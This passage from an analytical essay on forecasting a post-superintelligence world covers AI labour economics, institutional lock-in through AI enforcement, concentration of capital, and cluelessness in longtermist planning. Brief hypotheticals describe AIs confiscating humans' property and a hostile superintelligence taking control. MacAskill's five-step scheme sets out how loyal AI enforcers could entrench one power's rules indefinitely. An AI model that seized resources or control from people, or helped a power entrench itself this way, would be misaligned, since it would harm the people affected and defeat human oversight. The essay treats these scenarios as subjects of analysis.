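The first chips would pay for themselves much faster than later ones. Once pay had fallen to $2 an hour, a $30,000 chip would take about twenty months to earn its price, even with free electricity. But pay falls in the worked example because the workers multiply while everything else stays fixed. Shulman expects AI to run robots that build factories, power plants and more robots, so these can all grow together. He estimates that good robots and solar panels could pay for themselves in well under a year, and thinks the whole economy could double within months. Rushing would raise costs. The chipmaker TSMC, for instance, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about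 $100 billion of plant and equipment, so chips would cost far more if one year's sales had to pay for all of it. Shulman argues that buyers would still pay, because the chips' work would be so valuable. Growth would continue until waste heat or some other physical limit stopped it.

An economy that can duplicate its best workers and its factories can grow enormously without any superhuman insight. The argument therefore gives a lower bound on what superintelligence could do, and a forecaster can assess it using facts about chips and wages. Shulman grants that even a vastly larger economy might extend forecasts of local storms by only a week or so, because weather is chaotic.

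Shulman also considers jobs in which people might insist on a human, such as caring for children. He imagines a robot nanny that never sleeps or loses patience and has learned from millions of other children. He thinks most people would not work all day looking after a stranger's child to afford a worse human nanny for their own. This is a persuasive argument that the robot would give better care, but some parents might also care who provides it, as people care whether a painting is an original.

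The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out the long-run effect on human wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing (producing energy, for example), from supplementary work such as crafts or hospitality. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

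Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the compute available, H is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. A person whose job would take c units of compute to replace earns A × c, because that is how much compute the person saves. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, or somebody would automate their jobs.

Labour's share of income is then H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most 8 × 10^27. He also cites an estimate that computers could one day perform 10^54, which would leave human workers with less than one part in 10^26 of all income. He puts today's computers at only about 10^21 operations a second. Even on the lower estimate for a single brain, all human brains together perform about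 80,000 times as many.

Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old pay. The fall from $100 to $2 in the worked example is possible because that example includes other inputs in fixed supply, such as land, and Restrepo's model doesn't. He acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them and might not be able to afford the fields they used to farm.

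In both calculations, pay ends up equal to the cost of replacing a worker with a machine. Both could be $2 if chips are plentiful and land is scarce, or near $100 if compute is scarce enough to be expensive to rent. Predicting that the two will be equal is much safer than predicting any particular wage.

Restrepo's end point is also easier to forecast than the path to it, because long-run wages are the same whether automation is limited by compute or by missing methods. If compute is scarce, machines take over each task only when that becomes cheap enough, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly when someone finds a method.

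Restrepo is much more cautious than Shulman about growth. In his model, growth speeds up when AI also does scientific research, but it doesn't explode. For example, if compute grows by 30% a year, and ideas become harder to find at a rate that lets technology grow a third as fast as compute, output grows by 40% a year. But he takes the growth of compute as given, whereas in Shulman's account a richer economy builds more chip factories, which make it richer still. Choosing between them therefore depends on how much machines can speed up the production of machines.

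### Ten thousand agents

Some of these ideas can now be compared with practice. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text.

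If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour. The actual cost of running the internal model is unknown, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the computing cost at several million dollars. Neither figure includes training the model. Mathematicians at $100 an hour would have cost $88 million for the same number of hours, though nobody knows how many hours they would have needed.

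OpenAI's use of agents supports the basic premise about copying. The company assembled a workforce larger than most universities' within days, without training each member. When the agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, OpenAI moved others over from different problems and gave them the solution. When a better version of the model became available partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to it. The company describes the switch as a routine update, which is roughly the attitude to individual copies that Hutter expected.

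It also illustrates Hanson's 1994 warning that copies of one mind might think too much alike for creative work. OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. According to Quanta Magazine, the agents' strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had got close to a solution without AI. Copying made it cheap to pursue their idea in thousands of ways at once.

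This case doesn't test the forecast about pay, because OpenAI ran its own agents on its own hardware and decided how many to use, partly to find out what the model could do. Market competition didn't push the number up to the point where one more agent was worth only what it cost to run. We also can't tell whether 1,000 agents would have found the proof too, and we can't infer from a single proof how fast an economy could double.

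### What economists leave unchanged

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Jan Kulveit argues that most economic models of the world after human-level AI are irrelevant or misleading, because economists change a few parameters and keep the structure. An economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit says the mathematics is usually right, but the hard part is choosing what to include, and economists made those choices for a world of humans.

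Market models assume that you can count the participants, but AI systems may copy, split and merge. Models also separate labour, which people do and nobody can own, from capital, which people own and which makes no decisions. AI could multiply like capital while learning and acting like labour. If AIs own property and have goals, their spending should count as consumption, so an economy could grow enormously without making anything that people want. Human preferences may not stay fixed either. Kulveit compares people living among much more capable minds to a five-year-old, whose parents can change what the child wants just by pointing out consequences.

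Hanson predicts that wages' share of world income will rise, while Restrepo predicts that it will fall to zero. Much of this disagreement is about whether copied minds count as labour or capital. In the worked example, labour's share of output is 50% if the copies count as workers and 0.02% if only the humans do, with the same prices and output in both cases.

Kulveit also criticises the argument that comparative advantage will protect human jobs. A busy lawyer hires a secretary even if she types faster herself, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from her legal work. But if she can start another copy of herself, typing costs her only the price of running the copy. Human work would still have some value in theory, but it might be worth one ten-thousandth of today's minimum wage, which could be too little to justify the trouble of dealing with a slow human. Restrepo's model accounts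 for copying by tying wages to the cost of compute, but it leaves out the trouble of employing people.

There is some evidence that economists overlook such things. In a draft titled *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026), an economist who had worked on AI for two years, admits that he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. Another economist, commenting on Kulveit's essay, generally agreed with it and added that journals accept small changes to established models much more readily.

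To support his case, Kulveit calculates that if a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, there is only a 0.6% chance that all ten are right. This treats the assumptions as independent and applies only to forecasts that depend on all ten. If a forecast depends on only three, the chance that all three are right is 22%. So it makes sense to check which assumptions each forecast depends on, rather than accept or reject the economics as a whole.

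If copies can merge, pay per worker becomes as hard to define as the size of the population. Hanson thought it particularly hard to see beyond the point where people could merge copies or split off parts of minds. But economists could still forecast the price of a task, because a customer who wants a contract checked would have to pay for the compute, and competition would keep suppliers from charging much more. Merging doesn't affect Restrepo's formula, which measures machine work in units of compute rather than by the number of machines.

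Shared memories would do more to undermine the forecast that prices fall to running costs. In *The Age of Em*, temporary copies cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody benefits from what they learn on the job. If a thousand copies could pool a day's experience, each could start the next day with up to a thousand days' experience, minus whatever they had learned in duplicate. The largest group would learn fastest, so a supplier that got ahead might stay ahead. Without a close rival, it could charge like the superorganism above, and far more for a skill that customers couldn't do without. Prices would then fall to running costs only for older skills that several suppliers had mastered.

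If copies have no interests, the forecast about prices is more likely to hold. Employers would not need to offer them pay to work, so their labor would cost only the hardware, power and training. Hanson made a similar point about emulations, whose pay would be so low that enslaving them would bring little extra profit. But most of *The Age of Em* would no longer apply, because software without interests would have no reason to marry, practice a religion or vote. Superorganisms would be easier to build because no member would resist deletion, though developers would still have to make the members loyal.

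These price forecasts hold only if people are free to make copies and at least two suppliers compete. Hanson thought strong global regulation of copying could keep wages up but would need surveillance that is hard to manage. A singleton could probably manage that surveillance.

Even if the forecasts are right, people need not be poor. Caplan reports on Econlib that he and Hanson almost completely agreed that humans may continue to live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running. In the worked example, a person receives $5,000 an hour from an average share of the land, buildings and machines, provided that person's property rights are still in force.

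## Persistence of early institutions

Property rights are institutions, and most institutions don't last long. Some writers think superintelligence could change that. If the rules in force when it arrives last for thousands or millions of years, anyone who knows those rules will know something about the distant future without having to understand a superintelligence's reasoning.

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of a civilisation, such as its values or rules, is very likely to last for a very long time. In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could make lock-in possible. The philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

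### How rules could outlast their makers

MacAskill begins with the reasons why past rulers failed to control the distant future. They died, and they couldn't choose the values of the generation that replaced them or set up institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Inventions, natural disasters, rebels and foreign armies upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles. Suppose that one power dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It could proceed like this:

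1. Store the goal exactly. The power trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal. The AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, then preserve an interpreter as well as a text.
2. Copy it. The power keeps copies of the weights in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all, and compares the copies to repair any errors.
3. Enforce it with loyal AI. Every robot soldier and police officer obeys the constitution, stops anyone from building disloyal ones, and consults the constitutional AI in doubtful cases.
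4. Check for drift. The AIs that do the enforcing learn from experience and may change, so the power regularly reloads the original to examine them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the American constitution means.
5. Keep rivals out. A dominant power has none. Two powers of similar strength could instead sign a treaty and build their military AIs to obey it, provided that each could inspect the other's.

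Error correction is the easiest part of the case for persistence to check. Suppose an AI has a trillion 16-bit weights, stored so badly that one bit in a hundred flips every year. If a power that wants to preserve it keeps 41 copies and resets each bit to the majority value once a year, a bit goes wrong only if it flips in at least 21 copies in the same year. For any given bit, the probability of this is about 2 × 10^−31 per year. The chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years is about one in 280 million. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the scheme offers no protection against an enemy who corrupts every copy at once.

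Storing the right goal is much harder, because developers can't write it in directly. If the constitutional AI has learned a slightly wrong version of the constitution, error correction will preserve the mistake. The AI will also face cases its developers never considered, such as whether two people who merge keep both votes. Reloading the original AI would produce consistent answers, but perhaps not the ones the founders would have given.

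Another weakness of the check for drift is that an AI from the first year would have to judge AIs that had become more capable over a thousand years of learning. The power could avoid this by forbidding its enforcers to become more capable. That might be safe for a singleton, but would be risky for a country with rivals.

MacAskill describes several other ways for values to last. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who can design their descendants can choose the descendants' values, and people who can edit their own minds can make their present beliefs unshakeable. A dictator wouldn't need to watch his subjects if they were all designed to approve of the regime. Once a civilisation has made every useful discovery, no new invention will upset the existing order.

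These accounts describe what a power could do if the technology worked, and nobody has yet built an institution of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weak points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it relied on some informal notes by Riedel rather than a detailed technical report. "AGI and Lock-in" later supplied much of the missing detail.

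### The arithmetic of survival

Let h be the chance that an institution falls in any given year. If h stays the same, the chance that the institution is still standing after T years is

(1 − h)^T.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. A constant h of about 3.6% would produce that figure. At this rate, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in seven quadrillion. An institution needs an h of about 0.07% to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, and about 0.00007% for a million years.

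But the risk that a constitution will end changes with its age. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier draft by the same researchers covering 792 constitutions, estimates that half last no longer than 18 years and 19% reach 50. If the risk were constant, only 15% would reach 50. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) reports that the risk peaks at about 15 years and then declines, much as the risk of divorce among Norwegian couples does after about six.

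How much this matters for a forecast depends on how the decline continues. Each curve in the table reaches 50% at age 18.

| How the yearly risk changes after that | Chance of reaching 50 | Chance of reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 15% | 1 in 53 quadrillion |
| Falls by about 10% each time the age doubles | 19% | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| Halves each time the age doubles | 19% | 1 in 90 |

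The last two curves agree at 50 years but differ by a factor of more than twenty million at 1,000 years. We can hardly tell from the record which to use, because few constitutions have lasted much past 50 years, though Sweden's lasted 165 before the country replaced it in 1974. We also don't know why the risk falls with age. Constitutions may become harder to overthrow as people grow used to them, or the weak ones may fail first. In the second case, a new constitution would not become more durable as it aged.

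Being easy to amend seems to greatly improve a constitution's chance of lasting. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution that is unusually easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that is unusually hard to amend. They argue that ambitious rulers replace constitutions they can't amend. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with the constitutional scholar Richard Albert, mentions John Locke's 1669 constitution for Carolina as an early example of a supposedly perfect constitution. Locke made it impossible to amend because he meant it to be permanent, but it didn't last.

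This is evidence against rigid rules that human officials enforce. It is weaker evidence against rules enforced by AI, since Vargas needed enough Brazilians, including soldiers, to go along with him, and an army of robots loyal to the rules would have refused.

Flexibility also makes survival less informative, because a forecaster could correctly predict that a constitution will survive and still be wrong about most of its contents. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found that a text correlates with its predecessor at 0.98 after a year with amendments and at 0.53 after a replacement. If successive amendments are independent, the similarity falls to 0.98^n after n such years, so 31 years with amendments would change a constitution about as much as replacing it.

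Anthropic's share structure raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that a trust elects a majority of its board. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended. The ability to amend them should help the trust last, if companies resemble countries in this respect, but it also means that the trust could still exist in a century and have quite different aims. The trust also depends on other institutions. If its own terms, the company and the legal system each had a 1% chance of failing every year, the arrangement would have even odds of lasting 23 years.

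The average lifespan of past institutions hardly matters for predictions about the very distant future. Suppose there is a 90% chance that rules enforced by AI will be as fragile as national constitutions, and a 10% chance that h, their annual chance of ending, is one in a million. The chance that they last a thousand years is then about 10%, and the chance that they last 100,000 years is still about 9%. Nearly all of both figures comes from the 10% case, in which the technology works. Settling whether h is 3% or 4% for ordinary constitutions would therefore do little to resolve disagreements about lock-in.

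An institution might also start out fragile and become reliable. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, then uses those to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". To last forever, the government has to keep getting better at holding power, quickly enough that the remaining risks add up to a small total. If its chance of failure stays at 10% in every period, it has only a 17% chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to last a million years. If the chance of failure halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

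### Effects that last for centuries

An institution can also influence the distant future after it has disappeared. Economists have published many studies of such effects, including well-known ones that link the death rates of European colonists to the quality of institutions today, the slave trade to poor development in modern Africa, colonial boundaries to poverty in Peru, and medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis. If these findings are right, early conditions can help predict the distant future even when no early rule survives.

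In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly checked whether the effects reported in 25 persistence studies reflected geographical trends rather than the influence of history. When he allowed for the trends, the effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

The underlying problem is that neighbouring places resemble one another, so data on 250 towns in a few similar regions contain much less information than data on 250 unrelated towns. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated this with simulated data. They scattered 250 towns over a square and gave each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two independently of each other, but gave nearby towns similar values. A test that ignored this similarity found a relationship between the two variables 38% of the time,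 when it should have found one by chance only about 5% of the time.

Conley and Kelly reanalysed one leading result from each of 30 published studies, using a method that allows for trends and for similarity between neighbouring places. Two results remained significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. In two thirds of the studies, the effect was reversed in at least one region. Conley and Kelly write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

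Voth is more confident. In *Persistence*, he questions the recent critiques and concludes that persistence is real, though he agrees that misattribution and selective reporting are common. He and Voigtländer are also the economists behind the finding about pogroms. Joseph Francis used language models to recode their sources and called the result fragile. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) replied that none of their conclusions changed even when they accepted his coding. But *Persistence and Historical Evidence* finds statistical and historical errors in two prominent papers that trace the rise of the Nazi Party to the distant past.

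Conley and Kelly's agnosticism seems right for the literature as a whole. Even a real effect may not help a forecaster much. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of r, knowing one gives −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information about the other. A correlation of 0.3 between a region's institutions in 1600 and its income today would give only 0.07 bits.

MacAskill could accept all this, because he argues that people in the past lacked the means to control the future. The persistence studies examine what happens when nobody can enforce an old rule. If their results had held up, they would have shown that some things last without enforcement, which would have made lock-in by AI more plausible. Their weakness removes that support but doesn't affect the argument that technology could make lock-in possible.

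### Who will own the capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel predict that after full automation, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save the most and invest for the longest term. This forecast depends on private property lasting.

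The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. As the rich accumulated hammers, for example, the return on hammers fell and the wages of people who could use them rose. Robots that can use hammers would remove this limit on concentration. Capital would stay useful however much of it there was, and its owners would receive almost all income.

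The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national income Gini on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation, income inequality might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich saved at a higher rate or earned a higher return, inequality would keep rising towards 1.

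While property rights stay fixed, competitive selection favors the fortunes that grow fastest. A family with a thousandth of the world's wealth whose fortune grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's will own half of it after 345 years, provided the property rights last that long. If the yearly chance of a revolution or confiscation is 1%, the chance that they do is about 3%. If it is 0.07%, the chance is about 79%. With an advantage of ten points, the family needs only 69 years, and property rights have about a 50% chance of lasting that long even at a 1% yearly risk. But faster divergence makes the outcome more likely only if faster economic growth doesn't also make upheavals more frequent.

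Trammell and Patel know that they are assuming stability. They write that AI might "lock in a more stable world" in which the shocks that used to break up fortunes no longer happen, and they expect the rich to use trusts to restrict what their heirs can do with the wealth. In a footnote, they also mention a precedent for abolishing such restrictions. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, a legal device that kept land in one family by preventing each heir from disposing of it.

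The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises and calls it "basic math". But he objects that several premises are unstated and hard to believe, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions among far more capable minds, and that everyone respects private property forever and at any scale, even for claims to whole galaxies. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligences to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that property has not been robust to changes of this size in the past.

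Property rights might persist without protecting what people own now. If AIs can own capital, those told to maximise returns will probably become richer than any human investor. Mowshowitz thinks that if AIs come to own most capital, they might respect one another's property but confiscate that of humans, as powerful groups have often done to rich but powerless ones. Kulveit also expects the human share of capital to fall towards zero.

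The forecast also depends on a government strong enough to protect enormous fortunes for centuries that never taxes them heavily or confiscates them. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on capital to prevent the outcome they predict, and they think democracy could survive automation, partly because ordinary people may still be able to do a great deal of damage. Mowshowitz expects a surviving democracy to redistribute on a huge scale. If democracy doesn't survive, whoever holds power will decide who owns what. A government that leaves the fortunes alone is still possible, particularly if the rich control it, but most of the forecast's uncertainty is about whether there will be one.

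In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) says he kept losing track of the economic argument because it involves how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries cooperate. Changing one rule can even reverse the conclusion. Trammell and Patel write that if governments permanently capped inequality, the future could belong to the people with the most children instead of those with the most savings.

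### That something lasts, and what

It is much easier to argue that some feature of the world will become permanent than to predict what form it will take. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards. So if lock-in is still ahead of us, we are by definition uncertain about what will be locked in.

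Suppose eight constitutions for the world are equally likely, and one of them is certain to become permanent soon. Knowing that this will happen gives no information about which one it will be. Once it has happened, learning which constitution was adopted provides three bits of information, which are as good for predicting the year one million as the following week. A forecaster living just after such a lock-in could therefore predict some features of the world much further ahead than one living just before it.

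Lock-in may even make the distant future harder to predict today, because it preserves the effects of chance events. If one project reaches superintelligence a week before its rival, society might be governed by that project's values for as long as it exists. Without lock-in, many later arguments, mistakes and rivalries could undo the effects of that one-week lead.

MacAskill points out that keeping power helps rulers protect whatever they value. Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. People with opposite aims do similar things to stay in charge, so we can expect the winners, whoever they are, to entrench themselves. This is instrumental convergence applied to governments. The argument is stronger for them than for an unknown agent, because anyone who has won a struggle for power probably wanted it. MacAskill also thinks that people who become dictators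 are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Even so, a dictator might reflect and change course, or give up power.

Forecasts about specific values tend to become vague over long periods. MacAskill thinks it possible that the founders of the United States will have shaped the very distant future, if the country wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on their liberal ideas. He describes those ideas as having survived "in modified but recognisable form" for 250 years. They might still be recognisable after another 250 years of change at that rate, but after a million years almost any outcome could count as a descendant of liberalism. MacAskill argues that whether America or China comes to dominate would matter in the long run even if either country's system of government later changed dramatically. But a forecaster who can't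 say how the two futures would differ learns very little from knowing which country won.

MacAskill expects, as a judgement rather than a calculation, that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. That would mean a lot is at stake this century, but it would improve foresight only modestly. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, an observer in 2100 who knew everything that had happened by then would still have a typical error 82% as large as before.

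### Lock-in against selection

The arguments from competition and from lock-in both concern the long run, but they assume different conditions. Selection continues only if no power is able and willing to stop it, while lock-in lasts only if such a power exists or if rivals can't take anything from one another.

Accurate copying can keep a constitution unchanged for a million years, but it also enables selection, which requires traits to be inherited faithfully. Copying preserves the earliest rules if rival institutions are prevented from growing, and otherwise spreads the rules that grow fastest.

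A rule can also lose its importance without anyone breaking it. Suppose a rule covers 99.9% of the world's resources but slows their growth by one percentage point a year. A rival without the rule would catch up after 690 years, and after 1,380 years the rule would cover only a thousandth of all resources. People who reinvest everything catch up with those who value leisure in the same way. The survival formula would still give the rule a 100% chance of surviving, because h was zero throughout.

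Lock-in lasts only if it suppresses competition, because strong competition erodes it, so at most one of the two can be the main basis for predicting a given future. Trammell and Patel's forecast seems to combine them, with fixed property rules and a contest among savers, but the combination is unstable. As the contest goes on, wealth concentrates among fewer owners, who have enough of it to rewrite the rules, and everyone else has more reason to want them rewritten.

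Space settlement might begin with competition and end with a lasting division of territory. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If whoever arrives first keeps a system, settlers will race for the empty ones, and Hanson's argument about the frontier will predict their behavior better than any constitution will. Once they have claimed everything within reach, nobody can grow except by trade or gift, and the shares they hold then could last indefinitely. If the systems are auctioned before the race, the richest bidders at the time will hold those shares instead.

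A forecaster who can't tell which process will prevail shouldn't average the outcomes expected from each. If there is an even chance that a generous constitution becomes permanent and an even chance that competition rewards greed, the average is a moderately generous world, which neither process is expected to produce.

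## What this means for preparing now

People who have to decide what to do this year may find forecasts like these too uncertain to act on. Their objection amounts to a short argument:

1. It makes sense to prepare for something only if you can foresee something about it.
2. Nobody can foresee anything about the world after superintelligence.
3. So it makes no sense to prepare for that world.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is the strong claim, which a single useful forecast refutes. A weaker premise would be that nobody can foresee the later world in enough detail. The argument would then be valid only if the first premise said that preparation requires detailed foresight, which is false. A hiker packs a first-aid kit without knowing who will get hurt or how. She only has to think that injuries are likely enough, and that bandages help with enough of them, to justify carrying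 the kit.

The strong claim would also rule out more than its users usually intend. As Bostrom noted in 1998, it leaves no reason to try to steer the future at all. Some people support research on giving superintelligence good goals but dismiss plans for digital minds or space law, arguing that nobody can know what the world will be like by then. If they can't know anything about that world, they can't know that it will be better with a well-meaning superintelligence than with a hostile one.

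They could reply that our foresight fades gradually, so that we can foresee the first year after superintelligence but not the first century. That position is reasonable, but it gives up the strong claim. It also leaves open how quickly our foresight fades, and whether what remains is enough to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### Two kinds of cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no sufficient reason to think that an act's long-run effects are good rather than bad. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) starts with a small act, helping an old lady across the road. This delays her and the helper by a few seconds, and through them many other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born and affects others, who affect others in turn, for as long as there are people. The differences between what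 this child does and what the other would have done almost certainly matter more than one safe crossing.

Greaves shows that these effects probably don't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero, and the distance grows with the number of effects.

The fact that small causes have huge and unforeseeable effects is no objection to preparing for superintelligence. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two stories cancel in the expected value, which we have to base our decisions on, so they give us no reason not to help her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

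Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will be systematically better than another's, other reasons to think that they will be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

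Plans for superintelligence often reduce one danger while increasing another. Merging all the leading AI projects into one would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also make it easier for a few people to seize power. Suppose that merging is worth +10 if racing is the greater danger and −8 if concentrated power is. If the evidence supports any probability from 30% to 60% that racing is the greater danger, the expected value of merging could be anywhere from −2.6 to +2.8.

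Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should have such a range of probabilities rather than a single one. She considers several rules for what the person may then do. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both merging the projects and leaving them separate. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so it permits neither option.

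Neither rule favours inaction, because leaving the projects separate is one of the two acts we are clueless about. Some measures avoid the problem. For example, if independent inspection of whichever project is ahead is worth +1 in both cases, it beats doing nothing at every probability in the range, though it might not beat merging.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes. If so, we may be clueless even in simple cases, such as helping an old lady. That would be a serious problem for ethics, but not a special reason against preparing for superintelligence.

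### Effects that later events cancel

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney tries to measure how much it matters for longtermism that our foresight fades with time. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts might affect the very distant future. Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state that lasts, and compares two ways of spending $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries, which give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life in total. The other pays for work to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example from engineered diseases.

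The second grant succeeds if humanity survives the next thousand years and otherwise would not have. But later events could cancel this success. A war might destroy civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. Tarsney uses r for the expected number of such events per year. If civilisation never leaves the solar system and its value stays constant, the expected value of the grant is

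EV = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

where v is the value of civilisation per year, p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance of survival, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect after t years. The integral starts a thousand years from now and ends 500 million years later, when the Sun may have made the Earth uninhabitable. Unless r is tiny, the result is very close to pv/r.

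Tarsney deliberately chooses a low value for p. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10^−14, or one in 50 trillion. In a second model, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and v grows with the number of stars they have reached. The table gives the extinction grant's value in both models as a multiple of the health grant's value.

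| Cancelling events per year (r) | Average wait for the first | Value if people stay in the solar system | Value if they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

In the second model, the extinction grant is better if r is below about 0.000135, which Tarsney finds plausible but not obviously true. In the first model, r would have to be below about 0.000000012, which Tarsney considers a very demanding threshold.

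Tarsney then argues that we shouldn't rely on a single guess about r. Suppose you think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people ever settle the stars and, if they do, only a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. The resulting one-in-a-million chance of a 47-million-fold return already makes the extinction grant about 47 times as good as the health grant. But the conclusion may then rest on tiny probabilities, perhaps 10^−18 or less, of enormous benefits, and he accepts that many people distrust such reasoning. This is less of a worry if his value for p is much too low, as he suspects.

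A planner needs rough values for p, r and v, and has to know that v is positive, but doesn't need a description of life in the distant future. Tarsney mostly assumes that v is positive. Complex cluelessness could return here, because someone who can't tell whether a civilisation shaped by superintelligence would contain more happiness than misery doesn't know whether preserving it is good. They still have a reason to work on making it better.

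Tarsney suspects that r is higher for changes to institutions and values than for survival, because later generations can easily undo a reform, or introduce it themselves if we don't. This is right for the institutions we know. But if AI made lock-in possible, r could become very low for whatever rules were in force at the time, and a reform made just before lock-in would be worth far more than the same reform made a century earlier.

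### Leaving it to better advisers

Even if preparing now is worthwhile, it might be better to wait. If superintelligence turns out to be hostile, it will take control, and our plans for everything else will fail. If it turns out to be helpful, it can make better plans than we can. So the only thing worth working on today is making it helpful.

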